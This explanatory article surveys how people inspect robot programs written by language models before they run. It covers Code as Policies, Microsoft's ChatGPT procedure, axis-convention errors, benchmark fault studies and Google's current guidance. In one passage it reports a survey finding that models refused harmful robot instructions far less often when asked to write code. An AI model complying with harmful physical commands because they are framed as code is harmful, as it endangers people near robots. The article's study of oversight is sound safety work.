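# Human inspection of language-model-generated robot code before execution

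## What is generated robot code, and where does human inspection come in?

Generated robot code is a program that a language model writes to control a robot. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of it, and they can write code because those collections include code. A person types or speaks a request, the model writes a program for it, and the robot carries the program out. Programming a robot by hand for every new task is slow and takes specialist knowledge. Two Google researchers, Liang and Zeng, hoped to ease this problem in *Robots That Write Their Own Code* (2022), but they warned that such programs might make hardware behave in unintended ways unless somebody checked them each time.

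In an inspection, a person examines the generated program before it runs on the physical robot. This person, called the reviewer, decides whether the program may run.

A person can inspect generated robot code because the program exists before the robot moves. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, their survey of the field, that other ways of steering a robot with a language model don't provide this opportunity. An end-to-end policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction straight into robot actions, and nobody can read its learned weights as a list of steps. A model can also choose one action at a time, with the robot performing each immediately, so the transcript records decisions already made. A program sets out in advance what to do, when to branch and what to repeat, and a person can read and change it.

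### From a request to a moving robot

Suppose someone asks a robot to move right until it sees the apple. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a language model some sample requests with matching code and then gave it new requests. For this one the model wrote two lines of Python, a common programming language. Without the prefix `robot.` on the second command, they are:

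```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

Both `detect_object` and `set_velocity` come from a function library, the set of named commands that a generated program may call. People prepare the library beforehand and tell the model which commands it contains. The values in brackets are parameters. `detect_object` takes an object name, and `set_velocity` takes a speed along each of three directions. In this program, a positive `y` means right.

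The words `not detect_object("apple")` form a condition, a test that is either true or false. `while` turns the two lines into a loop. The program tests the condition, sends the speed command if no apple is in view, and tests again. Once the vision software detects an apple, the condition is false and the loop ends.

The request contained no number, so the model supplied 0.1. The next request was to do it again but faster, to the left and with a banana, and the model wrote `y=-0.2`. If these values are in metres per second, the robot first moves at ten centimetres a second and then at twenty. A reviewer therefore has to judge values that the requests did not specify.

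The two lines also don't cover a room without an apple. In such a room, the loop would run forever, or until something else stopped the robot. Once a program of this kind is running, its code rather than the model determines the next step, and it handles only the cases it checks for. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) makes this point about the whole approach.

Neither command moves a motor directly. *ChatGPT for Robotics* (Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues, 2023) describes library commands as wrappers, which are short names for larger pieces of software. `detect_object` might start a computer-vision model. A command such as `move_to(x, y, z)` might start software that plans a path around obstacles and then sends instructions to a drone's motors. Newer systems keep this arrangement. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) says that in ARCHITECT, a system that writes and revises programs for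 robot arms, the available control commands determine what the robot can do.

The last step, from command to motion, depends on the robot's body. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had language models steer a four-legged robot by sending it speeds for moving forward, moving sideways and turning. A separate neural network, already trained to walk, converted those speeds into joint movements. On a robot with wheels, simpler software does the conversion. One example is the *diff_drive_controller* in ROS, a widely used collection of open-source robot software. It controls bases that steer by turning their left and right wheels at different speeds. Such a base cannot slide sideways, so the controller uses the forward and turning speeds and ignores the rest.

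If that base ran the apple program, it would stand still, testing for an apple over and over. A robot that can move sideways but follows the usual ROS axes would go the wrong way on the same line, because positive `y` points left. Conventions can differ even within one machine. bebop-autonomy's *Coordinate System Conventions*, a page for users of a small drone, lists positive `y` as left for standard ROS messages and as right for the drone's own attitude. Foote and Purvis (2010) wrote the ROS standard, *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, because such mismatches often cause bugs.

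Stopping is a similar case. The program has no line that halts the robot when the apple comes into view. The ROS wheel controller stops the robot if no new command arrives within a set time, but another library might keep the last speed. The two lines look complete, but a reader needs the library's documentation to know whether the robot will stop.

### Where a person can step in

Between the request and the end of the motion there are five points at which a person could catch a mistake.

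| Point | What the person examines | Inspection before execution? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The wording, before a program exists | No |
| Program text | Commands, parameters, conditions and loops | Yes |
| Plain-language summary | A description in ordinary words of what the program will do | Yes, at second hand |
| Preview | The expected motion, in simulation or drawn over the real workspace | Yes, at second hand |
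| Run | The robot as it moves | No |

Clarifying a request before any code is generated can prevent errors. When Vemprala and colleagues told ChatGPT to fly a drone to "the turbine", it replied with a question about which of two turbines they meant. But checking the request isn't inspection, because there is no program yet to examine, and even a clear request can lead to a faulty program. Summaries and simulated previews are produced from the program, so reviewing them counts as inspection, although the reviewer sees only a description of the program or a prediction of its effects. If the summary omits a step, or the simulation puts a table in the wrong place, the robot may do something the reviewer didn't approve.

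A slow first run on the real robot may be a sensible precaution, but it counts as execution because the motors are already turning. Watching a robot and stepping in is a different task from reading a program, and researchers study it separately. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), for example, 27 people supervised a simulated robot in a tunnel and chose when to intervene.

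Working systems often combine several of these points. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a robot arm. The user asks the arm to, say, put a green apple in a white box, and the model writes a program from the function library. Software computes the resulting motion and flags problems such as excessive speed. The user can ask the model for a correction, read the new code and watch a simulation before sending the program to the arm.

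### Matching the request and being safe

A reviewer has to check whether the program does what the person asked and whether it is safe to run with this robot in this room. Reviewers can easily assume that a program that passes one check also passes the other.

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave two teams of its researchers a day to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. None of the researchers was a robotics expert, and only one team could use Claude. Using a control program that Claude had largely written, that team told its robot to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds. This would take the robot five metres, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed towards the people sitting there, and the organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it hurt anyone.

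Anthropic attributes the error to the humans' arithmetic, and the robot did exactly what they had commanded. A reviewer who compared the program with the instruction would have found that they matched. The reviewer could have read the speed and duration in the program, but nothing about the table, and the same values would have been harmless in a larger hall. The apple program on the wheeled base is the opposite case, because it fails to do what was asked but endangers nobody.

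Checking whether code matches a request takes more than comparing words, because requests leave out details. Li and colleagues note that an instruction to open a drawer rarely says how far. "Move right" could mean the robot's right or the speaker's, and a speaker who mentions an apple may want the robot to stop beside it or only to find it. The generated program contains assumptions about these details, and some may be wrong. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that programs carry out mistaken assumptions as faithfully as correct ones.

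A reviewer needs to check safety separately from task success, because a robot can complete its task and still break safety rules. In simulated kitchen tests that Li and colleagues report, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. Those robots followed end-to-end policies rather than readable programs, so the figures don't measure how often generated programs break safety rules. A reviewer also can't rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. The same survey describes a simulation study in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions given as ordinary text requests, but 25% when the models had to write robot programs.

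Robot code differs from ordinary software largely because running it can change the physical world in ways that correcting the code doesn't undo. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet formula can usually fix it and recalculate, but if a robot sweeps a glass off a table, correcting its program won't repair the glass. Ordinary software can also do damage that restoring the old code won't reverse, such as ruining a database, but a robot can injure a person's hand.

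Physical results also vary between runs because an object may lie at a slightly different angle, a sensor reading may be a little off, or the gripper may slip. Li and colleagues point out that estimating a program's reliability takes repeated trials. Programmers can usually rerun a software project's tests after every change with little effort or expense, but for a robot, somebody has to build the test, pay for the robot's time and put the room back as it was.

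Software safety checks do not help much either. Before running a program, Liang and colleagues checked that it did not load extra software or use commands that execute arbitrary text as code. These precautions are reasonable for protecting a computer, but the apple program would pass them whether its speed was set to 0.1 or 10.

### Who the reviewer is

Robotics engineers are the best equipped to read generated robot code. They can follow a loop, and they know or can look up which way positive `y` points and whether the robot stops when commands cease. But they may know much less about the room where the program will run or what the person making the request wanted. There may well be no engineer to review the program if the system no longer needs one to write it. Vemprala and colleagues contrast the usual arrangement, in which an engineer "in the loop" writes code, with the one they hope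 for, in which a user "on the loop", possibly without technical training, gives instructions in everyday language and judges the result.

That leaves the end user, who wants the robot to do a task and has no training in robot programming. Kim and colleagues have in mind people such as laboratory technicians and health workers, who know their own field well but not how a robot arm moves or what makes its motion dangerous. Participants in the *SkillComposer* (2026) user study had at most beginner-level experience of robotics or programming, and their tasks included programming a robot to prepare a meal and feed a person in care. Such a user may be the best judge of the request and of the patient, but not know what a parameter of 0.1 will do.

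Trained operators fall somewhere in between. They know the machine and its routines and may be able to follow a short program, but inspection competes with their other work for attention. The amount of code to inspect depends on how fast the model writes. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the robot-dog tasks with a newer Claude model working alone. The model wrote about a thousand lines of code and finished five tasks in an average of twelve minutes. The researcher present connected a laptop, typed the opening prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Such approval counts as inspection only if the person examines what is about to run, and at that speed a careful reader would soon become the slowest part of the process.

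Working with a model may also leave people less prepared to review the code it writes. In Anthropic's original experiment, the team with Claude produced about nine times as much code as the team without it. Nobody tested what either team had learned, but members of both guessed that the team without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library.

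## Who proposed that people check the code, and what did they ask for?

Early proposals from Google in 2022 and Microsoft in 2023 described how a language model could write programs for robots. Only the Microsoft researchers included a step in their method where a person judged the code. The Google researchers' system ran its programs without this step, and they mentioned manual checks later, in a blog post.

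### Google's warning

Liang and colleagues called their method Code as Policies, a policy being whatever decides a robot's next action. They described its programs as interpretable because they are code, which makes them easy to change and reuse. They did not argue that a person reading the code would catch faults before the robot moved, and the method does not pause for anyone to read it. The only check is the software safety check mentioned earlier, which searches the program's text for import statements, `exec`, `eval` and names containing double underscores (these names can give access to Python's inner workings). If the search finds none of these, the program runs.

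A reviewer of these programs might have to read more than the main program. When a program calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the system prompts the model to write it, and the new function may call others that the model must also write. On 37 robot-related programming problems, the strongest model solved 95% with this technique and 81% without it. But a short main program can leave most of the work to functions several layers down, and a fault in any of them can affect what the robot does.

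Liang and colleagues did want people to read the sample programs in the prompt closely. Bugs in those samples lead to bad answers, so anyone who gets faulty code from the model should look there first. The researchers judged the model's own code by running tests and counting completed tasks. In a simulated table-top setting, with instructions and object descriptions that the examples had not covered, the robot completed 80% of the multi-step tasks and 62% of the tasks that depended on spatial relationships. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether a particular response would be correct.

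Liang and Zeng warn in the conclusion of their November 2022 blog post that generated programs may cause unintended behaviour "unless manually checked per runtime". The phrase most naturally means a check before every run, which would be a lot of work when a robot writes a new program for each request. A household that made thirty requests a day and spent three minutes checking each program would read code for an hour and a half every day.

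Liang and Zeng proposed building limits into the commands that a program can call. A limit on `set_velocity`, for example, could reject any speed above half a metre per second. They added that researchers still had to find out how to make new combinations of familiar commands equally safe. A robot can break a glass without exceeding any limit if it lifts the glass, carries it past the edge of the table and opens its gripper. Somebody who read the three commands in order might notice the danger. Manual checking could therefore cover a gap that the limits leave, although Liang and Zeng did not say who should do it or how.

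### Microsoft's procedure

In February 2023, Vemprala and colleagues published a procedure with an explicit place for a reviewer. It has four steps:

1. Developers define a function library, give each command a descriptive name and connect it to the robot's existing software.
2. They write a prompt that states the task and lists the commands that ChatGPT may use.
3. The user evaluates the code, "either through direct analysis or through simulation", and tells ChatGPT what is wrong with its quality or safety.
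4. After as many revisions as necessary, the final code goes onto the robot.

The word "either" in the third step makes reading the code optional. A user can follow the procedure by watching a simulated drone reach its target, without ever opening the code.

Vemprala and colleagues put the requirement more strongly in their conclusion. They reasoned that language models will eventually produce incorrect answers, so people should supervise the quality and safety of the code before it runs on a robot. They also opposed giving such tools full control, especially in safety-critical applications. Elsewhere in the paper, they said a person must monitor the system and intervene if it behaves unexpectedly. Their phrase "on the loop" covers both reviewing the code and monitoring the system, which may include stopping the robot.

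The standard for approving a program is less clear. In their accompanying post, Vemprala and colleagues wrote that the code can go onto the robot "when the user is happy with the solution". But they also warned against putting ChatGPT's output directly on robots without "careful analysis" and encouraged readers to use simulations first. A user can easily be happy with a program without having analysed it, particularly the "potentially non-technical" user the researchers had in mind.

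### Why a program seems worth reading

The best argument for inspection is that a program shows what the robot will do in situations that may not come up during a test. Suppose a program has a line that makes a robot arm pull twice as hard if a drawer sticks. A reader can find that line even if the drawer slides freely in every trial. With an end-to-end policy, somebody would have to jam the drawer and run the robot to find out how it responds.

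Programs are also easy to correct. In the apple program, changing 0.1 to 0.05 halves the speed and affects nothing else. In *CaP-X*, a study of how well language models write robot programs, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe traditional hand-written robot code as highly interpretable and geometrically precise. They write that end-to-end policies lack interpretability and perform poorly when their surroundings change, unless developers collect more data and retrain them.

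A team can also save an approved program, run the same text again later and compare any new version with it line by line. The approval covers only that text, since the model may write something different if the user repeats the request. Developers can also keep a network unchanged between runs, but they have no readable version of its behaviour to approve.

End-to-end policies do give some indication of what a robot is about to do. *Gemini Robotics*, Google DeepMind's 2025 report on its robot models, describes a network that can display the paths it expects the robot's arms to take over the next second. The report presents this as a gain in interpretability, and it may well help engineers understand a mistake, but one second is too short for a person to approve a movement.

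The argument for code has its own limits, because a reviewer can read the program only down to its library commands. The command `detect_object("apple")` is clear, but it doesn't show what the vision software will mistake for an apple. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google model that plans a task and then hands the movement to a separate end-to-end policy. A command that starts such a policy may look like any other line, but a reviewer also can't tell from it how the robot will move.

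When developers give the model more basic commands, the program shows more of the robot's behaviour but is harder to read. Fu and colleagues tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. The models succeeded more often when they could use convenient commands that people had prepared than when they had only basic ones such as `solve_ik`, which calculates the joint angles that bring a robot's hand to a given position. Fu and colleagues nevertheless recommend judging general-purpose robot programmers mainly on basic commands, because ready-made ones restrict what a program can express. A reviewer would need to understand geometry as well as Python to follow the resulting code.

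The same experiments give a reason to have people review the code. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote programs that succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched that rate when it had to write a single program from basic commands without seeing the results. Coding agents have improved since then. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that newer ones, including Codex with GPT-6 Astra, write planning programs that also work on unseen problems.

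Models in the *CaP-X* tests usually did better if they could run a program, read a record of what happened and write another. This creates more work for a reviewer, because one task may now produce several programs. The model writes each new program after the previous one has moved things, so approving the first gives little assurance about the third.

Developers may also choose methods that work better than writing readable programs. In *Gemini Robotics*, a model that controlled a real two-armed robot by writing code succeeded in an average of 25% of attempts across three tasks. The same model reached 65% when it saw ten demonstrations and produced a series of arm positions instead of a program. The demonstrations gave it extra help, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change in output alone. But developers may still prefer the second method, which gives reviewers a list of numbers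 to inspect instead of readable code.

### What the proposals leave open

Neither group gave enough detail for somebody to carry out an inspection and know whether it was a good one.

| Question | Google, 2022 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How skilled must the reviewer be? | Not stated | Possibly non-technical |
| What should the reviewer look for? | Unintended behaviour | Quality and safety, with no definition of either |
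| When does the check take place? | At each run | Before the code runs on a robot |
| How much time should it take? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Do reviewers find the faults? | Not tested | Not tested |

Vemprala and colleagues listed five kinds of information to include in a prompt: constraints, the environment, the robot's current state, the goal and sample solutions. They gave the person judging the result no similar list of things to check.

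One of their examples shows why a list would help. They asked ChatGPT to make a household robot cook an omelette, using four commands for finding, approaching, picking up and using objects. The program collects the eggs, pan and oil, and pours the egg mixture into the pan. Its last command to the robot is `use_item("stove")`, which turns on the stove, according to a comment in the code. It then prints "Enjoy your omelette!" without waiting for the eggs to cook or turning off the stove.

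A less obvious problem is that the program sometimes gives `go_to_location` coordinates and sometimes the name of an object, and the description of the command doesn't make clear which it accepts. Depending on how the developers wrote the command, the robot might stop with an error halfway through.

Vemprala and colleagues printed this program to illustrate good prompting, and their caption praises the clear definitions of the commands. They did not present it as a finished, safe program. Still, its steps come in a sensible order and its comments are reassuring, so a reader without a checklist could easily approve it. A cook with no technical training could find the problem with the stove if someone suggested checking the state of the kitchen after the program ends. Finding the inconsistent parameters requires someone who can program.

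The paper's demonstrations don't show how much skill a reviewer needs. Vemprala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT could turn everyday feedback into code changes and concluded that non-technical people could work with it easily. That is good evidence that such people can request corrections, but they first have to notice the errors. In the paper's conversation about a drone that avoids obstacles, the user showed technical knowledge by pointing out that the code ignored the drone's current heading and reminding ChatGPT of the `get_yaw()` command.

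The researchers seem to have known the method was unfinished. They expected others to develop proper ways to test, validate and verify generated robot code.

### What Google tells users now

Google has dropped the manual check from its main guidance on Gemini Robotics, its current family of robot models. Other developers may ask their users to do more checking. In Anthropic's robot-dog trial, a researcher approved commands before they ran, but this was a procedure for one experiment, not advice to customers.

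The change was already visible in 2025. The system in *Gemini Robotics* gives the model a task, a description of the function library and pictures of the scene. The model writes code, the system runs it, and the model looks at the result and writes more. This loop has no step for a person to approve the code, although the report cites both the Google and the Microsoft proposals as earlier work. The report's safety section relies instead on software closer to the motors to prevent collisions and limit the force of contact, and on training to teach the model not to do things like putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

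Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google released in July 2026, carries out tasks by calling the developer's functions or by running generated code, according to Google's guide *Gemini Robotics ER*. The guide warns that models make mistakes and robots can cause damage, and it makes the user responsible for keeping the area around the robot safe. Its tips for better results include using plain language, supplying clear images and dividing long tasks into steps, but not reading the code.

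Keeping people away from a robot is sensible whether or not anyone has read its program. This reduces the harm a fault can do, but it doesn't remove the fault, and a robot alone in a room can still break things there. It also isn't possible for a care robot that has to be close to a person to feed them.

The sample program in Google's *Task orchestration*, a tutorial for the same model, prompts the model to put a blue block in an orange bowl. It carries out every `move` or gripper command the model requests without first getting a person's approval. The robot is imaginary, so the commands only print messages, and the program always reports to the model that they succeeded. A developer who connected a real arm would have to add an approval step and a test of whether the commands succeeded.

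The tutorial includes what it calls a safety limit, which ends the loop after fifteen rounds. But the model can request several commands in each round, so the limit doesn't restrict the number of movements. The model requests commands and receives the results before deciding what to do next, rather than writing a complete program, so a reviewer could approve individual movements but couldn't read the whole plan in advance.

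Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a summary of the model's properties and limits, also requires users to exercise discretion before using the model commercially or in public, and prohibits safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. The ban is stricter than the 2023 position of Vemprala and colleagues at Microsoft, who asked only for supervision in such settings. It also excludes some of the health workers whom other researchers hope to help with generated robot code.

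Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a safety page written for an earlier version, compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. One safeguard is the model's ability to notice people and stop work, but the company cautions that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. It has not tested its models on every make of robot, and it holds users responsible for using them safely. The company doesn't ask users on this page to read the code, though they could reasonably decide that their responsibility includes doing so.

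Some recent research also has software do the checking. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* addresses the rigidity of earlier generated programs by returning control to the AI agent after each tool runs, so the agent can check the outcome and choose the next step. *Embodied First Exam* lists systems in which agents check and retry their own commands, or develop tools in simulation before controlling a real robot. In one system, an agent revises the tools that another agent uses. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) still involves people, and examines how human guidance and simulated experiments help agents develop robot programs. Such guidance can improve a program, but it differs from deciding whether the finished version may run.

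In Google's newest safety tests, the model decides when to involve a person. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain. With this approach, people don't have to read every program and could focus on the difficult cases. It works only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. If a model is confident but wrong that there are six metres of clear floor, it could send the robot forward five metres without asking for help.

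## Which faults show in the text of a robot program?

The early proposals asked people to check generated programs but did not list what to look for. Such a list would have to account for how much a reader can see, because some faults are visible in the program itself, while others can be found only by someone who also has the library's documentation, knows the room or watches the robot move.

### What the reader needs besides the program

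Liang and colleagues printed a short program for moving a drink can "a bit to the right". Without the prefix `robot.`, it is:

```
while not obj_in_gripper("coke can"):
    move_gripper_to("coke can")
close_gripper()
pos = gripper.position
move_gripper(pos.x, pos.y+0.1, pos.z)
open_gripper()
```

The gripper goes to the can, closes, moves by 0.1 along the y axis and opens. A reader with only the request and these six lines can check that no step is missing and that the order makes sense. If the model had left out `close_gripper()`, the robot would move away without the can, and the reader could see why.

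The loop at the top is harder to judge. It repeats until `obj_in_gripper` is true, and the gripper closes only after the loop ends. The program works if `obj_in_gripper` becomes true when the can is between the open fingers. But if it becomes true only when the gripper is holding the can, the loop never ends. The reader needs the library's documentation to find out which meaning applies, whether 0.1 means ten centimetres, and whether positive `y` means right.

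Other faults depend on the scene. For example, a program might move a can ten centimetres to the right while keeping the gripper at the same height, so that the can slides along the table. This is safe if the table is clear, but not if the can would hit a wine glass or go over the edge. Someone beside the robot can see this at a glance, but an engineer in another building can't tell from the program's text.

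Even on an empty table, the six lines don't show what the rest of the arm does, because the robot's software works out the elbow's path and each joint's speed when the program runs. Somebody has to see the motion, or have software calculate it, to find a joint that turns too fast or a pinch point where two segments of the arm could close on a finger.

Commands, parameters and loops can all go wrong in each of these ways.

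| What the reader needs | Command | Parameter | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request and the program | The robot picks up a cup and never puts it down | The request mentions a banana, but the program looks for an apple | The program should search every room but leaves the loop after one |
| The library's documentation | The program calls `pick` twice, but the robot can hold only one object | `y=0.1` should mean right but means left, or an angle is in degrees instead of radians | The loop ends, but the robot keeps its last speed |
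| Knowledge of the scene | `go_to("kitchen")` runs in a building without a kitchen | The target position is where a glass stands | The robot waits for an apple that isn't there |
| The motion | The arm's path creates a pinch point | Reaching the target makes one joint turn too fast | Repeated small movements spill a full cup |

These groups sort faults by what the reader doesn't know, so one person may easily see a fault that another misses. An engineer who uses a library every day, for example, already knows its axes. A reader can also notice that a fault is possible without knowing whether it will happen. A reviewer can see that the loop that waits for an apple has no time limit, and ask for one, without knowing what is in the room.

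Documentation doesn't always include what a reviewer needs to know. Liang and colleagues found that one of their vision models detected blocks more reliably when the program called them "square" instead of "block". A careful reviewer who saw `square` in a program about blocks might well change it to `block`, making the robot worse at finding them.

### Backwards, right and left

The first version of *Code as Policies*, from September 2022, pairs the apple program with another one. The request is to move backwards if the robot sees an orange:

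```
if detect_object("orange"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0.1, y=0, z=0)
```

Many readers would expect positive `x` to mean forwards, as it does in ROS, and conclude that the sign is wrong. On a ROS robot they would be right, because the robot would drive towards the orange at ten centimetres a second.

But the program may be correct for a different robot. In ROS, `x` points forwards and `y` points left. The orange and apple programs both treat `x` as backwards and `y` as right, which is the ROS convention rotated 180 degrees. The two programs are therefore consistent with each other, and both would work on a robot whose axes are rotated this way.

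Other libraries define the axes differently. In a prompt from *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024), `x` points forwards and `y` points left, as in ROS. In *Forgetful Large Language Models* (2023), Chen and Huang told their models that positive `x` is forwards and positive `y` is right. The three commands from *Code as Policies* produce different movements under each convention.

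| Axes in the library | "Backwards", `x=0.1` | "Right", `y=0.1` | "Left", `y=-0.2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x` backwards, `y` right | Backwards | Right | Left |
| `x` forwards, `y` right | Forwards | Right | Left |
| `x` forwards, `y` left | Forwards | Left | Right |

With the middle convention, a reviewer could test the apple program, see the robot go the right way and wrongly assume that the orange program was fine too.

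Experience with one program can also mislead a reader about the next. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, a sample program moves an apple "a bit more to the left" by adding 0.2 to its `y` value, whereas the left-moving program in *Code as Policies* uses -0.2. *Code as Policies* also changes axes between its own examples. Its table-top programs move a block to the right by adding to `x`, while the drink-can program adds to `y`. Each may suit its own setup, but a reader can't assume that "right" refers to the same axis in both.

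People, not the model, appear to have written the orange program. Liang and Zeng later used the same pair to show how a model can go from an example task to a new one, and the orange task comes first. If the sign was a mistake, it was in the kind of sample the researchers wanted to keep free of bugs. The picture's description in their post mentions "moving backwards from oranges", which conveys the intention but contains no sign for a reader to check.

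Like the apple program, the orange program contains no command to stop. The same line of code could move the robot very different distances, depending on the library. If the library halts the robot after half a second without a new command, a robot moving at 0.1 metres per second travels five centimetres. If the library keeps the last speed, the robot travels six metres in a minute and continues until something else stops it.

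The apple program sends its speed command again on every pass through the loop, so the library's rule usually matters only once the loop ends. But if the vision software were slow and took a second for each search for the apple, a robot that halts after half a second without a new command would move forward in jerks.

In another example from the paper, the user asks why the robot stopped after running the program meant to move it left until it sees a banana. The model answers with a line that makes the robot say "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." This could reassure a reader without good reason, because seeing the banana ends the loop, but no command in the program stops the robot.

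A reviewer could deal with the missing stop by asking for one more line after each movement:

```
robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0, z=0)
```

This line stops the robot under either rule, so the reviewer doesn't need to look up which one applies. In the orange program, the line would have to follow a short wait, or the robot would hardly move. Adding a line can't make it clear which direction the robot will move. Somebody has to check the axes, or the developers could provide commands with names such as `move_right`, so that a reader doesn't have to interpret a sign.

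### What models got wrong in 2023

Invented examples show which faults are possible but not which ones models make. In late 2023, two research groups published collections of real mistakes.

*Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboEval, a benchmark of 16 errands for a robot in a building, such as delivering mail or asking people in every office what they would like to eat. The researchers worded each errand in five ways, and five models each wrote 50 programs per wording, or 4,000 programs per model. The programs could call eight commands, including `go_to`, `pick`, `place`, `ask` and `say`.

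A simple simulator ran each program from several starting situations. It tracked rooms, objects and people but didn't simulate physical movement. Software then compared the execution trace, the record of what the robot did, with rules for the errand. For instance, if someone asks how many conference rooms lack markers, a program that gives the correct number without visiting all the rooms fails the test.

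The researchers sorted the failures into three categories:

- Python errors, in which the code crashes or gets stuck, for instance because it uses a variable that it never defined.
- Robot execution errors, in which the program requests an impossible action, such as going to a room that doesn't exist.
- Task completion errors, in which the program runs to the end but doesn't do what the person asked.

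This sorting is based on how the simulator detected a failure, not on what a reader would need to know to spot it. For example, a reader who has learned from the function library's comments that the robot can hold only one object at a time can spot a misplaced second `pick`, but recognising an invented room requires knowing the building. Both are robot execution errors. Invented places and objects made up 33.7% of robot execution errors for GPT-3.5 and 80.5% for StarCoder, a smaller model trained on code. Somebody who works in the building could probably catch many of these inventions without understanding much of the program.

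The most common failure across the models involved the words "come back and tell me". Suppose the request is to see whether there is an apple in the kitchen, then come back and report. A faulty program might be:

```
go_to("kitchen")
if is_in_room("apple"):
    say("There is an apple.")
```

The robot makes its announcement in the kitchen, where the person who asked can't hear it. For the robot to return to that person, the program has to call `get_current_location` and save the result before the robot leaves. A reader can find this fault in the text, but only by noticing that the call is missing, because every line in the program looks reasonable. All of GPT-4's task completion errors involved either speaking in the wrong place or getting the first or last action wrong.

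Small changes in wording also mattered. Replacing "ask" with "inquire" seemed to make some models less likely to call the `ask` command properly.

Chen and Huang studied a single task in more physical detail, in which a robot arm had to pick up a small measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put the cylinder back. ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA-2 each wrote ten programs, and none of the 30 completed the task.

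The researchers recorded wrong facts in 29 of the programs and physically unsuitable steps in 28. Only five had faults that make Python stop with an error message, such as undefined names or missing imports. The other 25 had no such faults but still didn't do the job. Chen and Huang observe that faults that don't trigger an error message are less obvious because people may notice them only when the result is bad.

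Some of the wrong facts were object sizes. The prompt gave the cylinder's height as 15.5 centimetres, but one program used 6.5. The same program made the beaker 25 centimetres tall instead of 12. The arm's planning software models the objects from these sizes, so it would have planned around a cylinder less than half its real height. A value of `0.065` metres looks as plausible as `0.155`, so a reader would have to check the prompt or measure the cylinder to find the mistake.

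Chen and Huang attribute the errors to models forgetting what the prompt said, but copying could explain at least one of the numbers. The program gave the half-litre beaker a radius of 6.5 centimetres, which is the radius of the one-litre beaker in the researchers' sample program. That sample also calls `get_object_location`, a command missing from their list of permitted commands. A reviewer who finds a strange value in generated code may do well to look for it in the samples.

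One of the unsuitable steps was easier to see. The library's `pour` command carries out the whole pouring movement. After calling it, the program lowered the cylinder to the beaker, opened the gripper, and then went to "put the cylinder back" with the gripper empty. A reader could find this by noting what the robot is holding after each line. Reading the comments alone wouldn't help, because the comment next to the gripper command accurately describes it as releasing the cylinder.

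The researchers then gave the models a command for looking up an object's size and repeated the important constraints in the request. ChatGPT succeeded in six of ten attempts and LLaMA-2 in four. If the stored sizes are right, a lookup command also makes inspection easier, because the reader no longer has to check sizes typed into the program against a list.

Every attempt that still failed had at least an undefined name or a missing import. Python reports these faults by itself, but it may not report an undefined name until the line runs, when the arm could already be holding a full cylinder.

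### A fault that appears in the third room

Some faults are in the text but take patience to find. Hu, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *ROBO-INSTRUCT*, had a model write practice programs for training smaller models and used simulated worlds to reject the faulty ones. One of the rejected programs collects toys and takes them to the living room. In simplified form, its logic is:

```
for room in rooms:
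    go_to(room)
    if is_in_room("toy"):
        pick("toy")
        go_to("living room")
        if not is_in_room("toy"):
            place("toy")
```

Suppose there is a toy in the bedroom, one in the kitchen and one in the study. The robot takes the bedroom toy to the living room, finds no toy there and puts the first one down. It then brings the kitchen toy, but doesn't put it down because there is already a toy in the living room. It goes to the study still holding the kitchen toy and tries to pick up the third, but fails because it can hold only one object.

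With two rooms, the program would finish without an error but leave the robot holding a toy. A test in a small flat might therefore miss the fault unless somebody checked the gripper at the end. ROBO-INSTRUCT ran each program 100 times, choosing at random whether objects were present, to cover different paths through the code.

Hu and colleagues judge that people wouldn't easily find the fault in the toy program by inspection, but would easily recognise three other faults. They didn't test this with readers, though their judgement seems fair. Each line of the program is simple, and the condition before `place` could pass for a sensible precaution. The reader has to remember what happened in one room while working through the next.

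A reader who knows that the robot can hold only one object at a time could find the fault faster by checking whether the program can reach `pick` twice without passing `place` in between. It can whenever there is already a toy in the living room. The reader doesn't have to imagine the robot going through all three rooms, but does have to know to check for this.

### How often current programs fail

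The 2023 figures don't describe current models. Hu and colleagues later tested GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, on RoboEval's 80 requests. With one program written for each request, it solved 88.75%, compared with 83.75% for GPT-4.

Models from 2025 also did well on simple pick-and-place tasks in *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026). The 54 instructions asked a robot arm to move fruit, boxes or kitchen utensils. With half credit for partly completed tasks, the success rates when the models wrote code were 92.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, 90.7% for GPT-5 and 73.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude fully solved 46 of the 54 tasks, GPT-5 solved 44 and Gemini solved 25.

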